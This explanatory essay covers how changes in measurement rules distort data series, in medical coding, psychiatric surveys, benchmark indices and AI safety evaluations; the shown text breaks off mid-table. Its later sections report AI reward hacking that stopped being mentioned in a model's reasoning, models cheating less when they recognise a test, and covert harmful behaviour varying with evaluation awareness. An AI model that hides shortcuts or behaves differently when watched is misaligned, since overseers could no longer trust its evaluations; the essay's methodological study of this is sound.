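The error is larger for strong models than for average ones because the changed anchor reduced the slope A as well as the mean. If the third anchor had become one unit easier instead, the old model's error would have been 0.29 rather than 0.52. Using more anchors reduces the error, because a one-unit change in a single anchor moves the mean by a quarter of a unit when there are four anchors but only a fortieth when there are forty.

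### Finding a bad anchor

One check is to leave out each anchor in turn, link the scales with the other three, and predict the missing difficulty.

| Anchor left out | Predicted new difficulty | Actual new difficulty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.45 | −2.0 | −0.55 |
| 2 | −0.96 | −0.8 | +0.16 |
| 3 | −0.17 | 0.4 | +0.57 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.6 | −1.00 |

Anchor 4 has the largest difference, and dropping it restores the correct values of A and B. The sound anchors show differences too, because the bad one distorts the link used to predict them. An evaluator should therefore drop one anchor at a time and recalculate after each, first looking for a reason to drop it, such as the displayed file.

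With more data, testers can look for differential item functioning, where equally able people from two groups have different chances of passing an item. In the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, they sort people into bands by total score, compare the two groups' odds of passing the item within each band, and combine the results into one odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means the item works the same in both groups. With a discrimination of 1, an anchor that has become one unit easier would have a ratio of about 2.7.

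A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the measured quality are equally likely to give each answer, regardless of their group or the version they take. In the two-parameter model, this means that each item's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) are the same across groups or versions once the scales are linked. If only the discriminations match, a researcher can compare differences within each group, but not the groups' levels.

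These checks find only anchors whose difficulty changed differently from the rest. If the new scaffold had made all four anchors one unit easier, B would have absorbed the whole change, every anchor would have passed, and the new models would have looked more capable. Ruling out such a shift requires evidence from outside the anchors, such as results from an old model run on the new version.

AI evaluators also have too few models to detect most bad anchors. The standard error of a task's estimated difficulty, b, from n models with one attempt each is 2/(a√n), even if every model's level is known exactly and the task is at the ideal difficulty for those models. With a discrimination, a, of 1, that is 0.07 for 800 people and 0.67 for nine models. The difference between two calibrations on nine models each would have a standard error of 0.94, so a shift of one unit could easily be chance. Repeated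 runs of the same models would add little. For a small AI test, evaluators are likely to learn more from reading the transcripts for each anchor task than from a statistical test.

Item response models can't make up for a poor design either. *Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025), a teaching text, warns that no procedure can adequately equate tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability, although many practitioners believe these models can.

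### One scale for many AI benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted this to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A 2023 model and a 2025 model with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a chain of other models that each took several benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

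For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average, and for those with more than 40 it accounted for 81%. The researchers fitted the formula to these same scores, which makes agreement easier. The capability estimates also predicted METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85, which is a better test.

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the benchmarks' slopes affect the index. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of about 145, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same rise in percentage points represents very different amounts of progress.

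The index fixes its scale with two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Any error in placing them affects every other model's score. If new data raised the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a tenth of the distance between them, the index would still show it at 130, but a newer model at 160 would move to 161.1. Epoch AI's *FAQ* confirms that a model's value can shift when other models' results arrive, so anyone who quotes an index value should give its date.

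#### Known weaknesses

Some of the scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, and developers may publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. The newest and hardest benchmarks probably appear harder than they are, because few models have yet scored well on them. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any questions.

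A single number can't capture the different strengths of companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. This is differential item functioning across a whole benchmark. If SWE-bench Verified were the only link between two sets of tests, one taken mostly by Claude models and the other mostly by Gemini models, the score conversion would be wrong for both.

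*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, replaces the index's single capability with four. It points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so people and models can't share one order of difficulty. Another forum post, *General capability*, objects that the distances between scores on the index come from the modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, but the linearity comes from the formula. Nobody has an independent way to check that a rise from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as one from 150 to 160.

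The amount of overlap also matters. A set of notes titled *Epoch AI* describes Anthropic's internal version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even though both use the same method.

### Could safety results share a scale?

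The case for linking scores through shared items is strongest for dangerous capabilities. A model that can break into a well-defended network can usually break into a poorly defended one too, so hacking tasks plausibly have a common order of difficulty. Epoch AI already publishes separate scales for software engineering and mathematics, and a hacking scale would be a similar project. It would let evaluators follow models over several years even though each test becomes too easy within months. Supporters can also argue that a scale is useful if it predicts results on tests a model hasn't taken, even if no single underlying quality exists.

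Linking scores is harder for misbehaviour because refusing dangerous requests and being honest with users are different habits, and a developer can train one without the other. Suppose Model A behaves safely in 99% of runs on refusal tests and 80% on deception tests, while Model B does so in 92% and 98%. With three refusal tests and one deception test, A averages 94.3% and B averages 93.5%. If a revision changes the mix to two of each, A falls to 89.5% and B rises to 95%. The ranking reverses even though both models behave as before. A more elaborate formula would weight the tests differently, but it would still combine two different habits into one score.

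Such a scale might also measure capability instead of safety. A more capable model may refuse more disguised requests because it understands them better, and it may pass a deception test because it recognises the test. Both would raise its apparent safety. The second would also violate measurement invariance, since two models that are equally honest in ordinary use would get different scores if only one recognised the test. The average may also matter less than the worst result, because a model that is safe in most respects can still do serious harm in another.

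Evaluators can settle part of this disagreement by checking how well models' results on one kind of test predict their results on another. If the correlation is r, the typical error of a linear prediction is √(1 − r²) times the error from always guessing the average. At a correlation of 0.95, that ratio is 31%, which would justify a joint scale for many purposes. At 0.6 it is 80%, so refusal results would predict deception results poorly, and the evaluator should publish two separate series.

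## Telling a change in measurement from a change in the world

Often nobody has run a bridging study, and a reader has only a published series with a jump in it. Four checks can still narrow down the cause. They are best done in this order, because the first needs only dates and the last needs data from elsewhere.

| Check | What points to the revision | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The jump falls in the first period under the new rule | Something else may have started on the same day |
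| Sites | The jump appears wherever the new rule applies, and nowhere else | A national event also reaches every site |
| Neighbouring categories | They move the other way by a similar amount | Cases can come from records that had no category before |
| Independent indicators | They stay on their old trend | They may measure something slightly different |

The American switch to ICD-10-CM on 1 October 2015 is a good case to try them on, because its exact date is known and several data series jumped then.

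### The date and the sites

Hospital stays related to opioids rose by about 5% a quarter before the switch and by 3.5% a quarter after it. They rose by 14.1% between the last quarter under the old codes and the first under the new ones. Stewart and colleagues, who found the sudden fall in psychosis diagnoses, cite these figures from earlier research and add that the new version has almost five times as many codes relevant to opioids. The epidemic was growing, but it is unlikely to have sped up for just that one quarter, so the extra rise probably came from the change in codes.

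The date check needs data for short periods. Only the last quarter of 2015 would have used the new codes, so in yearly totals about a quarter of the effect would show up in 2015 and the rest in 2016, which would look like two years of faster growth.

Stewart, Crawford and Simon (2016), in *Changes in Coding of Suicide Attempts or Self-Harm*, tracked monthly diagnoses in ten health systems from April 2014 to March 2016. Diagnoses of self-inflicted injury or poisoning rose abruptly in the month of the switch to the new codes, consistently across the systems. That rules out a local cause, such as a new psychiatric ward at one hospital. When the size of a jump varies a lot between sites, as it did for psychosis, the more likely explanation is how each site implemented the new codes.

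Sites that did not switch codes are the most useful for this check. If a Canadian hospital network had kept its codes in October 2015, when American hospitals changed theirs, and had recorded the same jump in self-harm, the change in codes would be very unlikely to explain the whole American jump.

### Neighbouring categories and independent indicators

If a revision only relabels cases, those that enter one category must come from another. For opioids, codes for the adverse effects of medical treatment became more common at the switch, while codes for abuse and poisoning became less so. For self-harm, injuries of undetermined intent seemed to fall as self-inflicted ones rose, but the amounts varied widely between health systems.

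The old coding rules may explain why the two didn't match. Under ICD-9-CM, a deliberate overdose of benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) needed two codes, 969.4 for the poisoning and E950.0 for the intent. If a coder left out the second, the record showed a poisoning with no stated intent. ICD-10-CM puts both facts in one code, T42.4X2, with T42.4X4 for undetermined intent. Some of the new self-harm cases therefore probably came from records that neither series had included. An analyst who suspects this should also check the broadest total available, here all injuries and poisonings. If that total stays level, the cases have probably only moved from one category to another.

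Injuries in general show the same mixture of rises and falls. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* covers adults aged 19 to 44 in 12 states. After the switch, recorded hospital stays rose significantly for some categories, including brain injuries, drownings, firearm injuries and machinery accidents, and fell for others. Drownings and machinery accidents are unlikely to have both become more common in the same month, which suggests that the rises came from the change in coding.

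An independent indicator has to be unaffected by the revised rule. American death certificates had used ICD-10 since 1999, so the 2015 switch didn't affect the count of suicides. A sudden rise in suicides that October would have been some evidence of a real rise in self-harm. No such rise would be weaker evidence against one, since most people who harm themselves survive. In the drug survey, the independent indicator was the steady answers to the questions about drinking.

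Opioid deaths were also rising in these years. That supports the long upward trend in hospital stays, but only a jump in deaths in the changeover quarter would support the 14.1%.

### Segmented regression

The checks help to identify the cause of a jump. To measure its size, statisticians usually fit one line before the change and another after it:

Y = β0 + β1·t + β2·D + β3·(t−T)·D

Y is the rate or count, and t numbers the months or quarters. T is the first period under the new rule, and D is 0 before T and 1 from T on. β0 is the level at the start of the series, and β1 is the slope before the change. β2 is the jump at T from the level the old trend predicted. β3 is the change in slope, so the slope from T on is β1 + β3.

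The published growth rates for opioid stays are enough for a rough version. Because they are percentages, Y should be the logarithm of the number of stays.

| Term | Calculation | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| β1 | ln 1.05 | 0.049 | Growth of 5% a quarter before the switch |
| β2 | ln 1.141 − ln 1.05 | 0.083 | A jump of 8.7% above the old trend |
| β3 | ln 1.035 − ln 1.05 | −0.014 | Slower growth after the switch |

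So the switch accounts for a jump of about 8.7%, not 14.1%, because the stays would have grown by about 5% that quarter anyway. A year later, slower growth leaves the series only 2.6% above the old trend. This smaller gap doesn't show that the coding effect had mostly worn off, because the epidemic may have slowed and the old trend is only a projection.

The jump (β2) is usually easier to attribute to a revision than the change of slope (β3), because a rule that takes effect on one day should produce a jump on that day. A change of slope needs a further explanation, such as coders gradually learning the new system. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, call it essential to propose the form of the effect in advance, and note that researchers often don't. Someone who chooses between a jump, a change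 of slope and a delayed jump after seeing the graph will usually find that one of them fits.

Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so a series contains less information than its number of months suggests. If each month's deviation from the trend has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 30 months determine an average about as precisely as ten independent months would. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* recommends adjusting for this autocorrelation. Without the adjustment, the confidence intervals are usually too narrow.

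*Impact of the transition from ICD9-CM to ICD10-CM* (2026) applies segmented regression, with such an adjustment, to self-harm among children and adolescents in nine health systems over the 15 months on either side of the switch. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the monthly rate jumped by 38.5 per 100,000 at the switch, and its slope increased by 6.5 per 100,000 a month. By the fifteenth month, the rate was 38.5 + 14 × 6.5, or about 130 per 100,000, above the old trend. Most of that gap comes from the change in slope, which a coding switch explains less well than the jump.

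Coders may have needed a year to get used to the new codes, more teenagers may really have been harming themselves, or the change may have been seasonal. The fifteen months before the switch include only one October, so they are a poor guide to how much the rate normally changes when the school year is under way.

### When something else changes at the same time

Some health systems were trying to prevent self-harm during the same period, and the 2026 study concludes that the coding switch makes those efforts hard to evaluate. Segmented regression can't separate the two effects if a prevention programme started on the same date as the switch. Each change would need its own variable, but both variables would be 0 before October 2015 and 1 afterwards. Suppose the new codes added 40 cases per 100,000 and the programme removed 15. The regression would estimate a jump of 25, the same as if the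 codes had added 25 and the programme had done nothing.

If the change in measurement and the change in the world are far enough apart in time, a statistical model can include a separate term for each. The United States tightened its rules on the painkiller hydrocodone in October 2014, a year before the coding switch. *Pain-Related Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations Following Hydrocodone Rescheduling* examines the effect of the tighter rules on people with metastatic lung cancer. One check on the main result added a separate indicator for October 2015, and another left out patients diagnosed in 2014 and 2015. This approach works best with monthly data, because a yearly series has only one point between two changes twelve months apart.

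A comparison group that experienced only one of the changes also helps. A hospital that adopted the new codes but not the prevention programme would show the effect of the codes alone.

### Autism in Denmark

Autism diagnoses increased fivefold among Danish children born between 1980 and the early 1990s, according to Science News' *Increase in Denmark's autism diagnoses caused by reporting changes*. Denmark adopted new diagnostic criteria in 1994, and in 1995 its psychiatric register, which had covered only children admitted to hospital, began to include outpatients. *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Hansen, Schendel and Parner, 2015) estimated how much of the rise came from these two changes.

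The researchers followed all 677,915 children born in Denmark from 1980 to 1991 until diagnosis, death, emigration or the end of 2011. They used a Cox regression, which models the rate at which undiagnosed children of a given age receive a diagnosis, and represented each of the two changes as a variable that switches on at a particular date. A child born at the start of 1980 lived under the old criteria until the age of 14, and a child born at the end of 1991 only until the age of 2. The researchers could therefore compare children of the same age under different rules and estimate how much each change had raised the rate of diagnosis. The share of the rise explained by the changes is the part that disappears once the model accounts for them.

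| Change | Share of the rise explained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New criteria alone | 33% | 0–70% |
| Outpatient records alone | 42% | 14–69% |
| Both | 60% | 33–87% |

The first two shares add up to 75% rather than 60% because some children needed both changes to be counted. For example, a child whose symptoms were too mild for the old criteria, and who only visited an outpatient clinic, would not have been diagnosed without the new criteria. Without the outpatient records, the diagnosis would not have reached the register. This child is therefore included in both shares. The shares are consistent with 18 of every 100 additional diagnoses needing only the new criteria, 27 needing only the outpatient records, and 15 needing both. The totals are then 33 for the criteria, 42 for the outpatient records, and 60 for the two changes together.

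The intervals for each change alone are very wide, and the one for the criteria reaches zero. The new criteria applied without outpatient records only during 1994, so there is little evidence for dividing the effect between the two changes. Their combined share is somewhat better established, though the data are compatible with anything from a third to seven eighths of the rise.

#### The other 40%

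The remaining 40% is the part of the increase that the two changes don't explain, which isn't necessarily a real increase in autism. Stefan Hansen told Science News that growing public awareness and diagnosis at younger ages may also have contributed. If parents and teachers learn to recognise autism, diagnoses rise even if the number of autistic children stays the same. A real increase is also possible, but this study can't separate it from the other explanations.

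The 60% may also include some effect of growing awareness. If awareness grew quickly around 1994 and 1995, perhaps because the new criteria attracted attention, the model would attribute the effect of that growth to the reporting changes.

The remaining 40% is also a larger rise than it sounds. A fivefold rise that ends at 1% of children must have started at about 0.2%, an increase of 0.8 points. Removing 60% of that increase leaves 0.32 points, so diagnoses would still have risen from 0.2% to 0.52%, or 2.6-fold. Across the confidence interval, the remaining rise ranges from 1.5-fold to 3.7-fold. The 60% estimate applies only to Danish children born in those years, and can't be transferred to the United States or to children born since, whose diagnoses all came after 1995.

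Other diagnoses besides autism were also affected. *Temporal changes in sex- and age-specific incidence profiles of mental disorders* follows everyone living in Denmark from 1970 to 2016. New diagnoses of any mental disorder rose from 28.9 per 10,000 person-years in 1970–84 to 63.0 in 2005–16, and administrative changes appeared to influence the rates. When many unrelated diagnoses rise after the same change to a register, that change is a more likely cause than a real increase in all the disorders at once.

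### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

A measurement can change even if nobody revises the test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacking) also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the result that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. Anyone who measured shortcuts by searching for those terms would have reported a large improvement.

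The date check would have found nothing, because there was no new version of anything. The other three checks all work. Google had a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, the equivalent of a hospital that kept its old codes. Mentions stayed roughly constant in that run. The neighbouring category, shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, grew from 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts. Google also examined the solutions themselves as an independent indicator and found that features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

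These figures measure different things. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. The shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen about fourfold, from 112 to 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%, from 888 to 801. The 61% figure is based on word counts, and a model can use fewer words and still mention the shortcut. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

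Other models have had some exposure to the same pressure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If a misbehaviour rate depends on reading a model's reasoning, a fall between an unaffected model and an affected one needs supporting evidence about what the models did. The error doesn't show that the affected models hide anything.

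### One refusal rate in successive system cards

Segmented regression needs many data points on each side of a change, but a developer releases only a few models a year. System cards often include the previous model's result on the new test, which is better evidence.

Anthropic tests whether its models refuse clearly harmful requests and reports the result as a "harmless response rate". Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put the rate at 98.43% for Opus 4. Three months later, its *System Card Addendum* (2025) gave 98.76% for the successor, Opus 4.1. A reader with only those two figures would see an improvement of 0.33 percentage points.

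But the addendum also gives a new result for Opus 4 of 97.27%, which is 1.16 points lower than the same model scored in May. According to the addendum, Anthropic had added policy areas to the test, replaced a small part of the prompts and, for this shorter assessment, run it only in English, whereas the May test used several languages. The improvement of 0.33 points is therefore the 1.49-point difference between the two models on the new test, minus the 1.16 points lost because the test changed.

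Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* allows the same calculation for the Sonnet models. A third case comes from a later test of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes a score of 82% from the Opus 4.6 card. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports only 64% for Opus 4.6 and 94% for Mythos Preview.

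| Models | Old model, old card | Old model, new card | New model, new card | Effect of the test | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 98.43% | 97.27% | 98.76% | −1.16 | +1.49 |
| Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | 98.99% | 98.22% | 99.29% | −0.77 | +1.07 |
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, self-harm | 82% | 64% | 94% | −18 | +30 |

In all three cases, the new test was harder, so comparing headline figures from successive cards would understate the difference between the models. Because the scores are near 100%, the failure rates show this more clearly. The rate of harmful answers fell by 21% from Opus 4's headline figure to Opus 4.1's (1.57% to 1.24%), but by 55% when both models were given the same test (2.73% to 1.24%).

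The checks support this reading. Both older models gave harmful answers more often on the revised test, 1.74 times as often for Opus 4 and 1.76 times for Sonnet 4. The ratios are this close partly by luck, since the published margins of error would allow anything from about 1.3 to 2.4. In a separate Anthropic audit using simulated conversations, Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. However, the two models complied at similar rates on malicious coding and computer tasks. So Opus 4.1's improvement looks real but doesn't extend to every kind of request.

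The cards can't show which change made the test harder, because the new policy areas, the new prompts and the restriction to English were all introduced together. Anthropic could answer part of this question without running a model, by recalculating the May results for the English prompts alone.

The last column is also slightly suspect because testers often write new criteria to catch failures they have seen in existing models, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. According to *Section 8*, the updated self-harm graders check for problems reported in the card for Sonnet 4.6, including whether the model refers people to crisis services. If Anthropic also used those findings in training Mythos Preview, part of the 30-point difference reflects how closely the training matched the new criteria. Grading conversations from both models by the old criteria would show how large that part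 is.

A lower score on a changed test can still reflect a real difference between models. Mythos Preview's harmless response rate was 97.84%, well below Sonnet 4.5's 99.29%, and its card had added a category for illegal and controlled substances. The change in the test doesn't explain the drop, because Opus 4.6 scored 99.27% on the same test, new category included. The summary attributes almost the whole gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 to the new category, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. These figures imply that the category makes up at most about 7% of the test. A reader who removed it to keep the series comparable would have concluded that the two models were about equally safe.

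## When a conversion factor stops holding

A comparability ratio is measured on one set of cases. It holds for other years, surveys or groups of people only if their cases move between categories in the same proportions. In American death statistics, the ratio for Alzheimer's disease was out of date within two years.

### The Alzheimer's ratio

Under ICD-9, coders filed a death under Alzheimer's disease only if the certificate gave a definite diagnosis. They filed deaths certified as "Alzheimer's dementia" or "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia, which ICD-9 listed among the mental disorders. ICD-10 dropped this distinction, and nearly all the presenile dementia deaths moved to Alzheimer's disease. Using deaths from 1996, Anderson and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.5536 between the ICD-10 and ICD-9 counts for Alzheimer's disease. They also published three years of ICD-9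 counts for both categories, and their sum approximates the ICD-10 count.

| Year | Alzheimer's disease | Presenile dementia | Sum | Sum divided by Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 21,397 | 11,877 | 33,274 | 1.56 |
| 1997 | 22,475 | 13,622 | 36,097 | 1.61 |
| 1998 | 22,725 | 15,672 | 38,397 | 1.69 |

The 1996 figure almost exactly matches the ratio from double coding, so the shortcut probably works for the later years too. Anderson and colleagues put the ratio at 1.69 or more for 1998 and suggest it could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. Presenile dementia grew by about 15% in each of the two years, while Alzheimer's disease grew by only 1% in the second. Another year at those rates gives a ratio of 1.78. A ratio of 1.9 would require presenile dementia to grow by about 32% in a single year, so 1.8 is the better guess.

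An analyst who multiplied the 1998 count by the 1996 ratio would get 35,306 deaths, about 3,100 too few. If the ICD-10 count for 1999 had been 38,397, the same as the sum for 1998, the analyst would have reported a 9% rise when there was none. The conversion would also understate growth before the switch. Multiplying a series by a constant doesn't change its growth rate, so the adjusted series would rise by 6% between 1996 and 1998, although the combined deaths rose by 15%.

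More complete double coding didn't solve this, because the later ratio of 1.58 that CDC published still measures only 1996, even though it measures that year better.

The general condition is easy to see if we write the ratio as

C = 1 + (G − L)/D_old

where G is the number of cases the category gains under the new version and L is the number it loses. The ratio stays constant only while the net gain, G − L, grows at the same rate as the old count. For Alzheimer's disease, L was close to zero and G was nearly all presenile dementia, which grew much faster. Renal failure had the same problem. ICD-10 added end-stage renal disease to that category, and reports of it increased by about 1,900 deaths between 1996 and 1999. Anderson and colleagues estimate that this raised the ratio from 1.29 to about 1.4.

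Even a tiny drift in the ratio matters when the change being measured is small. The adjusted fall in influenza and pneumonia deaths from 1998 to 1999 was 458, and a ratio of 0.693 instead of 0.698 would erase it.

### Four ratios for alcohol use disorder

The same change of manual, from DSM-IV to DSM-5, nearly doubled one estimate of alcohol use disorder and cut another by a third.

| Survey | Period | DSM-IV | DSM-5 | Ratio |
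|---|---|---|---|---|
| American drug survey, 2020 | Past year | 5.4% | 10.1% | 1.87 |
| American alcohol survey, 2012–2013 | Past year | 12.7% | 13.9% | 1.09 |
| American alcohol survey, 2012–2013 | Lifetime | 43.6% | 29.1% | 0.67 |
| Surveys in nine countries | Lifetime | 12.3% | 10.8% | 0.88 |

The alcohol survey's ratios of 1.09 and 0.67 come from the same face-to-face interviews with 36,309 adults, so they differ because of the period covered. For a lifetime DSM-IV diagnosis, one abuse symptom at any age was enough. DSM-5 requires two symptoms, and the survey counted earlier symptoms only if they occurred within the same year. Someone who often drove drunk at 22 and couldn't cut down at 40 has a lifetime disorder under DSM-IV but not under DSM-5. More people have a single abuse symptom over a longer period.

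AI evaluators face a similar choice between reporting the share of runs with misbehaviour and the chance of at least one case in many runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs under the old rule and 10% under the new one, a ratio of 2. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in 20 runs is 64% under the old rule and 88% under the new one, a ratio of 1.37. In 100 runs, both chances are above 99% and the ratio is practically 1. The conversion factor for single runs therefore can't be used to convert the chance of at least one case in many runs.

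Slade, Chiu and colleagues (2016) compared lifetime diagnoses among 31,367 people in nine countries. Of those with DSM-IV abuse, 802, or almost a third, had too few symptoms for a DSM-5 diagnosis, while 467 diagnostic orphans gained one. Overall, diagnoses fell much less than in the American alcohol survey. The two studies covered different countries and used different questionnaires, and the published rates aren't enough to separate the two effects.

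#### The questionnaire and the old rate

The difference between the two past-year ratios, 1.87 and 1.09, also needs explaining. The alcohol survey's rate was 2.4 times the drug survey's under DSM-IV, but only 1.4 times under DSM-5. Part of the gap between the surveys comes from year and age, since the drug survey's figures are from 2020 and include people aged 12 to 17. But even in 2013, the drug survey's DSM-IV rate was 7.0%, far below the alcohol survey's 12.7%.

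The number and wording of the questions probably account for much of the rest. The alcohol survey used 37 symptom questions. When a survey includes questions about several specific dangers and conflicts, more people report at least one abuse symptom and qualify under DSM-IV, so switching to DSM-5 adds fewer people. Small differences in wording don't seem to be enough, though, since leaving out three additional abuse questions lowered the alcohol survey's DSM-IV rate only from 12.7% to 12.2%.

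The order of the questions can even determine the direction of the change. The National Comorbidity Survey Replication, from 2001 to 2003, skipped the dependence questions for anyone who reported no abuse symptoms, and so missed about a third of past-year dependence cases. In data collected this way, everyone with a recorded dependence symptom also has an abuse symptom, and so already has a DSM-IV diagnosis. The ratio therefore could not exceed 1 unless interviewers asked about craving separately. An analyst would conclude that DSM-5 was the narrower definition because interviewers had not asked the dependence questions of the people DSM-5 was meant to add.

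Multiplying the drug survey's 5.4% by another survey's ratio of 1.09 gives 5.9%, so an analyst would have mistaken the remaining 4.2 points of the 2020 rate, or nearly 12 million people, for a real increase. The drug survey's own ratio works better. Multiplying the survey's DSM-IV rates for 2015 to 2019 by 1.87 gives 9.9% to 11.0%, close to the DSM-5 rates of 10.1% to 10.7% that Bailey and colleagues report for 2020 to 2022. This agreement supports the ratio, although the survey also changed its questions in 2021.

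A conversion factor between two surveys can change even when neither survey switches to a new manual. Under DSM-IV, the alcohol survey's rate rose from 8.5% in 2001–2002 to 12.7% in 2012–2013, while the drug survey's rate stayed at around 7.5%. The ratio between them grew from about 1.1 to 1.8. Heavy drinking increased in the alcohol survey, which may explain part of its rise, but this doesn't explain why the drug survey's rate stayed level.

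### Reactions to the new standard

People applying a new standard can also change how they record cases, and a ratio measured before that change no longer applies to their data. When American officials relaxed ICD-10's rule about motor vehicles, the preliminary ratio for those accidents rose from 0.85 to 0.98. Anderson and colleagues warn that some states may have released figures that didn't reflect the change, so anyone choosing a ratio has to know which rule the state followed.

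Blood infections in newborns needed two ratios for the same revision. Errors in the ICD-10 software had lowered the count, giving a ratio of 0.91, and the statisticians planned to correct them starting with the 2001 data. They expected the corrected count to be higher than under ICD-9, so the 0.91 ratio would apply only to 1999 and 2000, and later figures would need a ratio above 1.

The evidence about clinicians and hospital coders is weaker. The growing gap in recorded self-harm among American teenagers after the switch to ICD-10-CM may come from coders gradually learning the new codes. If so, a conversion factor estimated from the first month would soon have been far too small.

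#### Training on the old test

AI developers can react much more strongly, since they can train a model on the old test or against its criteria. Suppose the old rule for deception covers only false statements and the new rule adds omissions. In 1,000 runs, last year's models made false statements in 80 and omissions alone in another 20, so the factor for converting old counts to new ones is 100/80, or 1.25. The developer then trains the next model against the old test, and its runs with false statements fall to 20 while those with omissions alone stay at 20. Its own factor is 40/20, or 2. Applying last year's factor to its 20 runs with false statements gives 25 deceptive runs under the new rule instead of the actual 40.

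Leaked questions have a similar effect on capability scores. Suppose models that have not seen the questions score 60% on the old version of a test and 50% on the new one. A later model that has seen the old questions scores 85% on the old version. Subtracting ten points predicts a score of 75% on the new version, but the model might score only 58%. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the model's results on public questions with its results on equally hard unpublished ones, as METR did with its tasks.

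### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, even if it has never seen the questions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this in an environment built to tempt models into cheating. One version of the prompt had an extra line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

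| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 0.93 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 0.21 |

We can treat the two prompts as the old and new versions of a test. An evaluator who had derived the conversion factor from Fable 5.1 and then ran Fable 5.2 only on the new version would have converted its 7% cheating rate to an estimated 7.5% on the old version. The measured rate on the old version was 34%, more than four times the estimate. This result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. However, Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed coding task that nobody had built as a trap, so its low rate with the line is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

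The effect doesn't always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct or wrong. peralice's line also hinted at what the test measured, which may be why it had such a large effect.

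Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers reduced models' awareness of being tested and decreased when they raised it. This pattern worries evaluators most. Because there are effects in both directions, no standard correction for test awareness can work for all models and tests.

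#### Claude Mythos 5.2

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). To see what this does to a bridge, let q be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is

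m = q × m_s + (1 − q) × m_u

where m_s is its rate when it suspects a test and m_u is its rate when it doesn't. Take an extreme case in which models never misbehave when they suspect a test. Without suspicion, they misbehave in 20% of runs on the old version and 10% on the new one. The other figures are also invented, apart from the 96%.

| | Suspicion, old version | Suspicion, new version | Measured rate, old | Measured rate, new | Ratio |
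|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 10% | 10% | 18% | 9% | 0.50 |
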